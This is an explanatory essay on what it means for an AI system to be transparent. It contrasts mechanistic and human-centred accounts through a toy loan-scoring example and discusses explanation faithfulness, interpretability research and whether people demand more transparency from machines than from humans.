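# Human-centred and mechanistic accounts of transparency in AI, and whether explanations make systems transparent

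## What it means to call an AI system transparent

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a system is transparent if people can know and understand its workings or behaviour. Legislators, engineers and people affected by automated decisions all ask for transparency, but they often mean different things by it. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) list seven definitions in use, from telling consumers in plain language what happens to their data to publishing whatever another laboratory needs to reproduce a result. They conclude that the word has too many meanings to state a policy aim by itself. Related terms do little to clarify it because, as *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) notes, writers often use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably.

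Many of these uses rest on two accounts of transparency. On the mechanistic account, a system is transparent to the degree that someone knows its components and processes, and how they produce its outputs. On the human-centred account, it is transparent to the degree that particular people understand what they need to for their purposes. The difference matters most when someone offers an explanation. An applicant refused a loan may learn all she wanted to know from the bank's letter giving the reason, while the bank's method of scoring her stays as hidden as before. The letter would then make the scoring system more transparent to her on the human-centred account, but no more transparent on the mechanistic one.

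### Why a published system can still be opaque

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers choose the general form of a calculation but leave many of its numbers, called parameters, unset. A training program then runs examples through the calculation, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the outputs are good enough to use. No one picks the final values or writes down a reason for any of them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may have hundreds of billions of parameters or even more than a trillion, according to *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023).

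Someone who has all of a system's parameters can run it and check every multiplication, but may still not know why it produced a given output. A single parameter usually means nothing alone, because its effect depends on the others and on the input. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, the philosopher of computing Hajo Greif compares the elements of a computer model to the letters of an alphabet. Unlike a brushstroke, which can stand for something in a painted scene, a letter has meaning only as part of a word or sentence. So a person can know the rule each element follows, and how it interacts with the others, without understanding what the whole is doing. Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of the knowledge in a large language model or of the reasoning behind its outputs.

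Size is only one source of opacity, which is the general name for a lack of transparency. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article on systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores, distinguished three:

- Secrecy. A company or a state withholds how the system works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, mention two of the motives: firms want to protect trade secrets, and they fear that people who know the rules will game them.
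- Lack of technical skill. The information is there, but the people it concerns cannot read code or mathematics.
- A mismatch between the computation and human reasoning. A machine-learning system may combine thousands of variables at once, in a way that corresponds to no train of thought a person could follow.

Disclosure, which means making information about a system available whether or not anyone understands it, ends secrecy, and teaching or a competent adviser makes up for missing skill. Neither does much about the mismatch. A company could publish every parameter of a network, and the network could still be opaque to the engineers who built it.

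### A lender and an applicant

A small example makes it easier to see what is at stake. Suppose that a lender gives every applicant a risk score by this formula:

score = 10 + 20m + 10d + 40md

Here m is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if she has not, and d is 1 if her debt is high and 0 if it is low. The last term adds 40 points only when both are 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more.

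| Missed payment (m) | High debt (d) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | accept |
| no | yes | 20 | accept |
| yes | no | 30 | accept |
| yes | yes | 80 | refuse |

The example applicant has missed a payment and has high debt. She scores 80, and the lender turns her down, which it would not have done for either the missed payment or the debt alone.

Real credit scoring is larger than this but can work the same way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors such as late payments and debt ratio, and cites interpretability as a reason for the choice. He also notes that borrowers can manipulate some of these factors. For instance, they can request higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which lowers their debt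 ratio without making them more likely to repay. A lender worried about such manipulation therefore has a reason to keep even a simple model secret.

The toy formula doesn't have Burrell's mismatch, since anyone can work through all four cases by hand. It can still be opaque to the applicant if the lender keeps it secret or if she cannot read algebra. If the lender replaced it with a neural network that used thousands of details of her spending, all three sources of opacity could be present together.

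### A property of the system or the situation of a person

Greif observes that writers on AI use "transparency" and "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for what a person is in a position to know about it. The mechanistic account is closer to the first use. On this account, what there is to know depends on how the system is built, and everyone who wants transparency is looking for the same facts. The human-centred account starts with the person, and two people with different purposes may need different facts about the same system.

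The division between the mechanistic and human-centred accounts is less sharp than it sounds, because both depend on what someone knows. Under the most frequently cited definition of opacity, which Greif takes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. People disagree about which elements are relevant. Perhaps the accounts are better distinguished by what determines how much a person must know before the system counts as transparent to her, which is the system itself on the mechanistic account and her purposes on the human-centred one.

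Liao and Vaughan's account is clearly human-centred. For them, transparency means enabling the relevant people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can do, where it fails, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. They separate a functional understanding of what a system can do from a mechanistic understanding of its parts and processes, and hold that the right mixture depends on who is asking and for what purpose. An engineer looking for an error, for example, may need to understand the mechanism. The human-centred account can therefore require the same knowledge as the mechanistic one, but only where somebody has a use for it.

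Someone who holds the mechanistic account would show the refused applicant the formula, the cut-off of 50, the values the lender entered for her, and the sum, 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 = 80. She could then compute any applicant's score.

Someone who holds the human-centred account would first ask what the applicant wants to do. Wachter and colleagues name three aims that a person in her place might have: to understand why the decision went against her, to contest it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result in future. If she believes that the lender has confused her with someone else, the useful fact is that its records show a missed payment, because without that entry her score would be 20. If she accepts the record and wants to apply again, the useful fact is about her debt. With low debt she would score 30 and the lender would accept her, whereas she cannot undo the missed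 payment. She can use either fact without seeing the number 40.

The formula also leaves open why a missed payment together with high debt should add 40 points, and whether such borrowers actually fail to repay. Greif reports F. J. Boge's distinction between opacity about how a model operates and opacity about what it represents. The applicant who has the formula knows how the model operates, but she may still know nothing about what it represents. The lender may not know either, if a training program produced the 40.

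### Explanations, faithful and plausible

The statement that she would have got the loan with lower debt is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the model itself. A chatbot that answers a question and then, on request, writes out its reasons has also produced one. Lipton distinguishes such explanations from transparency because they can be informative without showing how a model works. Some explanations consist of numbers, such as each input's share of the score. For this formula, calculating those shares requires a way to divide the 40 points between two inputs that earn them only jointly.

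The faithfulness of an explanation is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what caused the output. "Your missed payment and your high debt together put you over the limit" is faithful to the lender's formula. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "Your income is too low for a loan of this size" would convince many applicants, but it is unfaithful because the formula does not use income.

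Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against conflating plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, which the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because legal consequences depend on it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For example, the applicant who believes the letter about her income might take a second job, apply again with the same debts, and score 80 again.

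Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that marks the words in a text on which a model supposedly relied. The program marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model in the first case and distrust it in the second, so their decisions would improve, although the markings carry no information about what the model did with the text. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The results of these tests can vary across tasks and models, and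 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Three claims about what explanations do

People who recommend explanations as a route to transparency may be claiming any of three things.

They may mean that explaining a system's outputs makes the system transparent. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) says almost exactly this, but allows in the next sentence that a system can be transparent without being interpretable. A survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), reproduces a definition on which a model is transparent "in the sense that the user is presented with an explanation". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), an applied paper, makes the same assumption when it describes explainable AI as a field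 that increases transparency by simplifying outputs for human understanding. On the human-centred account, an explanation can make a system transparent if it gives the reader the understanding she needs, but presenting it to her does not guarantee that she will understand. On the mechanistic account, the applicant's letter does not make the system transparent, because she still does not know the formula.

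A weaker claim is that an explanation is partial evidence about the mechanism. A second lender with the formula 10 + 20m + 50d would also give the applicant 80, or 30 if her debt were low, so both lenders could truthfully tell her "with low debt you would have scored 30 instead of 80". This statement rules out every formula that ignores debt, but she cannot tell from it which of the two lenders she is dealing with. The difference matters for other applicants: somebody with high debt and a clean payment record scores 20 with the first lender and 60 with the second, who refuses him. Similar statements about other cases would narrow the possibilities further. Jacovi and Goldberg expect a gap to remain in general, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They propose that researchers grade faithfulness by degree and ask for which models, tasks or inputs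 an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The income letter is unfaithful, so it provides no evidence about the formula.

The remaining claim is that an explanation removes the need to know the mechanism. Wachter and colleagues defend a version of it. They recommend counterfactual explanations, which state how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They argue that none of the applicant's three aims depends on an account of the system's internal logic, so a firm can serve those aims "without opening the 'black box'". They do not claim that counterfactuals open the box, and they say in the same passage that making systems interpretable is of great importance and that researchers should pursue it.

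Their argument is strong for the refused applicant it was made for. If she pays down her debt, she can get her loan from either of the two lenders, as long as nothing else about her or the formula changes in the meantime, so she doesn't need to know which formula was used. A debt adviser whose next client has high debt and no missed payments does need to know, and he can't find out from the letter. Neither can an official who has to decide whether the lender treats some group of borrowers unlawfully. One applicant's counterfactual reveals almost nothing about how the score works for everyone else, so the official would need the formula itself or many decisions to compare.

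## Transparency as knowledge of a system's parts and processes

An official who suspects a lender of treating applicants unlawfully needs to know how its system turns applications into scores. On the mechanistic account, a system is transparent to the extent that someone has this kind of knowledge about it. It is hard to say what a person has to know about a system with millions or billions of parts.

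Philosophers often start from the definition of opacity as a failure to know all of a process's epistemically relevant elements. Humphreys (2009) proposed this definition for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and held that no human can examine and justify every computational step behind a simulation's results.

This definition makes transparency relative to a person and a time. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. He also says that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that only a simulation can solve today, the link between the model and its application would no longer be opaque, though the equations would be unchanged.

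Humphreys says only that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. Knowing all the smallest elements may not be enough. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone who has a complete list of a neural network's parameters is in much the same position.

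### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton distinguishes transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" He warns that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc methods try to establish how much particular parameters matter, which is part of how the model works. Knowledge of a network's mechanism therefore adds to transparency even if a researcher gains it by examining the network after training.

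He then distinguishes three levels of transparency. The first, simulatability, concerns the model as a whole. In its strict form, it requires that a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. The lender's formula easily meets this requirement. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human capacities are limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. It is also unclear whether to measure the size of the whole model or the work needed for a single case. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have thousands of branches although any one case passes through only a dozen of them. A loan officer could follow one applicant through such a tree in a minute without understanding the rest of it.

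If size matters this much, a model's type alone does not determine whether it is transparent. Lipton concludes that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very large model of these types. A person could work through a network of ten connections on paper, but not a weighted sum of a hundred thousand details of somebody's spending. People who, like the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, recommend simple models over complex ones with explanations attached therefore have to consider size as well as type.

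Decomposability concerns a system's parts, and requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. For example, a branching point in a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In the lender's formula, 20 is the number of points that a missed payment adds when debt is low. But such explanations can mislead. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who took that weight for the effect of the vaccine would misunderstand what it represents, despite knowing exactly how the model uses it.

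Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a single solution, even on unseen data. When Lipton was writing in 2016, nobody could guarantee in advance that the methods used to train deep networks would work on a new problem. He notes that humans have none of these three forms of transparency.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

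Lipton's levels apply to a model and its training. A working system also includes software, hardware and data, and Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes kinds of transparency that take these into account. She considers only the opacity that remains even for people with full access and the necessary skills.

Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. For the lender, this means knowing the scoring formula. Her example of systems that lack it is climate models, which combine sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. Programmers add local fixes, called kludges, to make these run together, and the fixes have no basis in climate theory. Such a model can appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though the kludges have changed what it computes.

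Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. One programmer might write the last term of the lender's formula as a multiplication, and another as a test of whether both conditions hold. In Creel's example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. The cosmologists had known what the packages were meant to calculate, but not how the code calculated it.

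Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements, and nobody could discover this by studying the algorithm or the code. Errors in the input can't be discovered that way either. The formula and the software may both be correct even if a clerk has recorded somebody else's missed payment under the applicant's name.

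Creel argues that a system can have any of these forms of transparency without the others. The cosmologists had functional transparency without full structural transparency, and the reverse can be true of neural networks. An engineer with the input and the weights (the parameters that set the strength of each connection) could trace the response of every neuron in a modest network and so predict how it will classify an image. She would know how the code works in this sense, but not why the network classifies the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so she would lack functional transparency. A technician with a complete record of the hardware and data for one run might know neither the algorithm nor the code.

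This is also an argument against Humphreys's earlier proposal that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that checking some programs would take longer than a human lifetime, and that someone who finished might still not understand how the steps combine. She objects to strict simulatability for a related reason. If following a single path from input to output were enough, a model could count as transparent because someone had followed the path that ends in an error message.

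### What a mechanism is

The engineer lacks an explanation that falls between a list of parts and a summary of behaviour. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have long studied such explanations, which describe mechanisms. Rabiza's (2024) paper on explainable AI, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, draws on Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end. In a heart, the entities include chambers and valves, and the activities include contracting, opening and closing. Their organisation, including when each valve opens, keeps the blood moving in one direction. Each part may have its own mechanism, and the explanation stops at the parts that the relevant science treats as basic.

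Scientists look for mechanisms by dividing what a system does into simpler tasks (decomposition) and finding the part that performs each task (localisation). Sometimes they also rebuild the system from their description to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition).

A very small network shows how these ideas apply to AI. Suppose that the lender replaces its formula with a network that has one neuron between the inputs and the output. The neuron computes

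h = max(0, m + d − 1)

which is 1 if the applicant has both a missed payment and high debt, and 0 otherwise. The network then computes

score = 10 + 20m + 10d + 40h

and gives the same four scores as the old formula. Its entities are the inputs, the neuron, the output and the connections. Its activities are multiplying, adding and replacing negative sums with zero. The neuron also has a role that a person can name, since it detects the combination of missed payment and high debt. Anyone who doubts this can intervene, which means changing the neuron's value on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. With h held at 0, the refused applicant's score should fall from 80 to 40 and the lender should accept her, as it would.

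Now suppose that another lender's network computes

g = max(0, 1 − m − d)

score = −30 + 60m + 50d + 40g

This network also gives 10, 20, 30 and 80 for the four kinds of applicant, but its neuron is active only for applicants with neither problem. For the refused applicant, g is already 0, so holding it at 0 doesn't change the score. Because the two networks give every possible applicant the same score, nobody could tell them apart by comparing inputs with outputs. On the mechanistic account, someone who has the complete table of scores therefore still lacks some knowledge of the system.

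### Trained networks as mechanisms

When there are only four kinds of applicant, the missing knowledge may not be worth having, because the table already gives every decision. But real systems have far too many possible inputs to tabulate. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that people who want such systems to be safe need to know how the systems work as a whole, because only that lets them anticipate behaviour in untested cases.

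One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this. An explanation that highlights the label as the influential part of the image is correct, but it does not explain why the model relied on the label rather than the fruit. The behaviour became easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons in the network that respond to both images and text. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

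They describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers match a separate method to each context. They accept that the results are often useful, but deny that these results add up to knowledge of the whole system. Their alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the internal parts of trained networks and tests what each part does. They want its practitioners to work as biologists do, combining decomposition, localisation and experiment, and discarding hypotheses that fail.

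Such research must first find the right parts. Creel doubted that a map of a deep network's components would help, because the neurons are so simple and so numerous. Rabiza answers that single neurons may be the wrong units, and that better candidates are circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a job together) and features (here, patterns of activation across many neurons that correspond to something recognisable in the input). Kästner and Crook reply similarly to the objection that large models are too complex to explain. Nobody could inspect the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3 one at a time, but a pattern may involve many parameters and recur in many places, which leaves much less to describe. They think the extent to which any given network divides into parts with distinct roles is an empirical question.

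A philosopher might object that a neural network is not a mechanism. Strict versions of the theory require an account of every causally relevant part, including the physical ones, but a network is a mathematical specification that usually runs as matrix arithmetic on a chip with no physical part for each neuron. Rabiza proposes treating descriptions of networks as mechanism sketches, which deliberately leave out physical detail. These sketches seem enough to explain why a model classified an image as it did. They are not enough when the hardware affects the result, for example when a processor is too slow for a self-driving car, and Rabiza makes an exception for such cases.

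Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a more exact standard. They define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level. The explanation is about the network itself, not the product built around it. A chatbot also includes a procedure for choosing words from the probabilities that its network computes, and may include tools such as web search.
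- Ontic. It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to idealisations that merely help people to predict it.
- Causal-mechanistic. It goes step by step from input to output without gaps. A correlation, like the one between hot weather and ice cream sales, does not qualify.
- Falsifiable. A test could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. "A neuron detects missed payments combined with high debt, and adds 40 points" can be expanded into an explanation that is behaviourally faithful to both of the small networks above. It is explanatorily faithful only to the one that computes h, because for the refused applicant the explanation gives the neuron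 a value of 1, while in the other network its value is 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the programme is intractable unless humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new cases, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They also allow that some models may memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Some systems may therefore never be transparent on the mechanistic account, however hard people study them.

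### Seeing a system and knowing it

The best-known criticism of transparency as an ideal is that people confuse seeing with knowing. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) trace the ideal from the Enlightenment to modern freedom-of-information laws. They find that it rests on the idea that observing a system produces insight, which in turn produces the knowledge people need to govern the system and hold it accountable. This assumes that the information is easy to read, that the audience is competent and interested, and that people will act on what they see. They argue that this kind of transparency is inadequate for understanding algorithms, let alone governing them.

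A network with published weights is a good test of the criticism. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it, record every activation and change any value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to being a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force perfectly and can move each atom at will. Researchers know each part of the network and can repeat any experiment on it exactly, yet they do not understand it.

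The mechanistic account requires knowledge, which disclosure alone does not supply, so this case does not refute it. The criticism does count against a policy that treats publication as the goal. Publication is still valuable because it allows outsiders to run experiments that could reveal the mechanism. Engineers who work out how their own network functions make it more transparent to themselves, even if they publish nothing.

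This reply does not answer another of Ananny and Crawford's objections. They want people to hold systems accountable by looking across them, at the people and institutions involved as well as the code, and not only inside them. Complete knowledge of the lender's network would not reveal whether staff overrule its decisions for some customers. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic knowledge is not enough to predict every effect of using a model in a particular social setting. A defender of the mechanistic account could count the staff and their habits as parts of the system, but she would then have to decide where the system ends, and that depends on what she is trying to find out.

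If transparency requires knowledge, the human-centred account is partly right. Knowledge always belongs to someone, so a system can be transparent only to particular people at particular times. Their purposes also affect what they need to know. Kästner and Crook say that a system's opacity is relative to an agent's interests as well as to what the agent knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose definition is the strictest, hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user already has and on what she wants to do. Someone who has to guarantee that a model is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. Even an accurate account of a mechanism may be useless to someone without technical training, and Rabiza warns that it may involve features that match no ordinary human concept.

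The two accounts are still distinct. A person's purposes can determine which facts about a mechanism she needs, but not whether a description of it is true. Whether the lender's neuron detects the bad combination or the clean record does not depend on who is asking. The mechanistic account also does not require the people affected by a system to understand it. Kästner and Crook observe that lay people's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone understands it deeply. The refused applicant could correctly believe this about the lender's system without knowing why it turned her down.

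## Transparency as understanding by the people concerned

The human-centred account requires the applicant, and not only an engineer, to understand what she needs to about the lender's system. Liao and Vaughan list many other people who need what they call an appropriate understanding of a system. Developers have to find faults and judge whether a model is ready for release. A firm deciding whether to build a product on somebody else's language model must know what the model can do. The product's users have to know when to rely on it. People who never use it may also be affected. For example, a public figure may worry about how a search engine built on a language model describes her life.

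Explaining individual outputs is one of four approaches to transparency that Liao and Vaughan describe. The lender could also publish a report on the purpose, training data and known limits of its scoring system. It could publish evaluation results, such as how often accepted borrowers fail to repay and whether the system's errors fall more heavily on some groups. Or it could state how uncertain a particular score is, for example when the training data included few similar borrowers. A bank deciding whether to buy the system would learn more from the evaluation results than from letters to applicants.

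People's existing beliefs also affect what they learn from such information. Liao and Vaughan call a person's picture of what a system can do and how it works a "mental model", and report that many people have mistaken mental models of language models. Fluent language encourages users to attribute human qualities to the program that produces it. An applicant who assumes that a loan officer read her file may misunderstand even an accurate letter about her score.

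The word "appropriate" leaves unclear what an applicant needs to understand. An applicant who never suspects an error in her record won't ask to see it, and a short, polite letter may satisfy her. The system is already transparent to her if her needs are limited to what she asks about. But if they include what she would ask about if she knew more, someone else has to decide what that is, and the lender has an interest in deciding that it is very little.

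### What honesty requires

Mei and colleagues set a stricter standard, that people should be able to decide for themselves, rationally and confidently, whether a system deserves their trust. An explanation should therefore be user-appropriate, meaning that its content, style and level of detail suit the reader. It should be user-centred, meaning that it explains behaviour the user has encountered in their own interactions with the system. It should also be honest, meaning that it is true, as comprehensive as necessary, and not intended by the system's builders or owners to deceive.

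The letter that gives the applicant's income as the reason for refusal is easy to read and concerns her own case, but it is false, so it isn't honest. If an explanation program wrote the letter and the staff believed it, nobody lied to her, but she would be just as badly misinformed.

Honest explanations still require some mechanistic understanding. A statement about what caused an output is true only if it is faithful, so somebody has to know enough about the system to check it, even if the applicant never does. Mei and colleagues point out that even experts may need interpretability techniques to disclose anything honestly. Some explanations rest on non-causal relationships, such as maps of the input features associated with an output. Mei and colleagues consider these useful to experts looking for errors but "of dubious honesty" for ordinary users. They fear that companies could use such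 explanations to persuade critics to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

How much anyone must know about the mechanism depends on what the explanation claims. The lender can truthfully write "with low debt you would have scored 30" without looking inside its system, by running it again with one entry changed. But if it writes that a neuron detects the combination of a missed payment and high debt, someone must have examined the network.

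"As comprehensive as necessary" is harder to define. Mei and colleagues warn that too little information leaves people dissatisfied, while too much can overwhelm them and reduce their trust. The statement about low debt is enough for an applicant who wants to reapply, but not for one whose record is wrong. So how complete an explanation has to be, unlike whether it is true, depends on the reader.

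### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers should start by saying what it means for a person to understand a system. Until they can do that, they have no clear goal for their explanations. People often assume instead that understanding follows once they have an explanation.

Philosophers of science have traditionally held that an explanation must be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for the decisions of a large neural network, because the causes are too many and too entangled. But he thinks people can understand things through representations that are not literally true. A subway map alters the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, yet passengers can find their way with it because it shows the right lines, stations and intersections. Engineers still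 use Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. In the same way, a simplified account of a network might help people understand it without being accurate in every detail.

Páez judges understanding by what it enables a person to do. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth knows why it is warming but doesn't understand why. To understand, he would have to be able to say what would happen in other circumstances, for instance if all human activity ceased or a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Being able to deliberately change a system's state is another sign of understanding. By this measure, an applicant who knows only that her debt counted against her understands less than one who can work out what paying it off would do.

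Páez thinks counterfactual explanations fall short, because someone who changes a few inputs and watches the outputs can only generalise from the cases she has tried. To answer "what if" questions properly, she needs some grasp of how the model works. He also rejects a purely functional understanding, because without that grasp people would have to trust the model like an oracle. A model that fitted past borrowers may fail when conditions change, and no one could tell this in advance from its record of accuracy. A court also could not assign responsibility for a harmful decision if it knew only how often the model had been right.

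Páez therefore recommends surrogate models, which are simpler models built to imitate a complex one that people can read instead. He says they should be as faithful as possible to the original and come with a clear account of where they fail. His account is based on the needs of users, but it still requires them to have some knowledge of the mechanism.

Some philosophers hold that only true explanations provide understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, describes this as a traditional view and finds no consensus on whether it or one of its rivals suits AI.

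Páez's claim that true explanations are out of reach is also open to question. In a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers (those between input and output), and that many different sets of weights would have fitted the training data about equally well. This is a serious obstacle for outsiders who see only the outputs. The lender's engineers, however, have the file of weights and can tell which set they are running. They lack an understanding of what the weights do together, and Páez is more convincing when he says that this is difficult to obtain.

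The same chapter explains understanding in terms of a person's success in using the system, but not every success shows understanding. The users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined program, with its random markings, would correctly decide when to trust the model but could not say what it would do with a different text. Being able to answer questions about untried cases seems a better sign of understanding than good decisions alone.

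### Whether people ask more of machines than of each other

A loan officer who refuses an application can usually give a reason, and few applicants ask how his brain produced the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people who want to see inside AI systems are applying a double standard.

They begin with evidence that human decision-makers are opaque too. Judges and loan officers rely partly on impressions and hunches they are not fully aware of. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A judge may settle on the outcome she thinks fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Even when she states how much weight she gave each factor in a sentence, how she arrived at those weights remains hidden.

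We accept reasons from such people, and are generally right to do so. Suppose Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. This is a good explanation, and a better one than a catalogue of her brain states, which hardly anyone who wondered why she stayed in could use. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires, the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think judges and officials explain their decisions in essentially the same way.

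They then argue that the standard of transparency should depend on how much is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides. If a person's reasons are good enough, something similar should be good enough from a machine doing the same job. Machines can already provide such explanations. For example, a car insurer's program could report which factors raised a driver's premium, or state that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that this should be enough. They worry that requiring people to be able to inspect the "innards" of these systems would keep deep learning out of the fields with most to gain from it. They support a right to an explanation, and disagree only about what kind people should get.

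In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the argument to two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent. Someone could accept that people and machines are equally opaque and still reject the second premise, because the best response might be to demand more transparency from both.

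Another objection is that a single scoring system may decide millions of cases, whereas a loan officer decides a few hundred. Zerilli and colleagues answer that this reach only raises the stakes, and that a person whose decisions had the same reach should meet the same high standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some kinds of situation. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues suspect that we demand more from machines partly because we falsely believe we understand how other people make decisions.

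The philosopher Uwe Peters disputes the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. He reinterprets experiments on "choice blindness", which others had taken as evidence that people don't know their own reasons. In one, psychologists asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then secretly swapped the photographs, showed each participant the face she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Most participants didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

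Peters points out that when participants in a follow-up study saw the same two faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended rather than the one they had originally picked. Other researchers misled people about how they had rated a policy statement, and some then defended the opposite opinion. The change in opinion was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

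He concludes that people who state a reason commit themselves to acting on it. If a recruiter says she rejected one candidate for lack of experience and then hires another who is no more experienced, she can expect criticism for inconsistency. To avoid this, she will tend to apply the reason she gave, even if it wasn't why she rejected the first candidate, so her explanations become a better guide to her later decisions.

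An explanation program attached to a separate model has no such effect on the model. Suppose the program attributes a prediction of reoffending to the prisoner's age, but the model used his ethnicity, which correlated with age in the training data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it. Peters also thinks that explanations that resemble human reasons could mislead people. We learn to expect that someone who gives a reason will stand by it, and may extend this trust to a system that cannot do so.

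Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and his evidence doesn't support anything stronger. The follow-up studies found that people repeated their choices, but this doesn't show that their stated reasons were the cause. The commitment also comes too late for the person who asked. If a loan officer wrongly tells an applicant that her income was too low, he may give more weight to income from then on. This would make him easier for others to predict, but she would still have a false account of her own case. His argument also applies less clearly to a chatbot that states its own reasons than to a separate explanation program. The chatbot's words stay in the conversation as input, so they can influence its later answers there, though usually not in conversations with other people.

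### Explaining a system without revealing it

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) also compares machines with people, but concludes that a system can be explained without becoming transparent. She uses "transparency" to mean that people have access to how the system works, which is close to the mechanistic account. Much of what she calls explainability would count as transparency on the human-centred account, so her disagreement with that account is partly about what "transparency" means.

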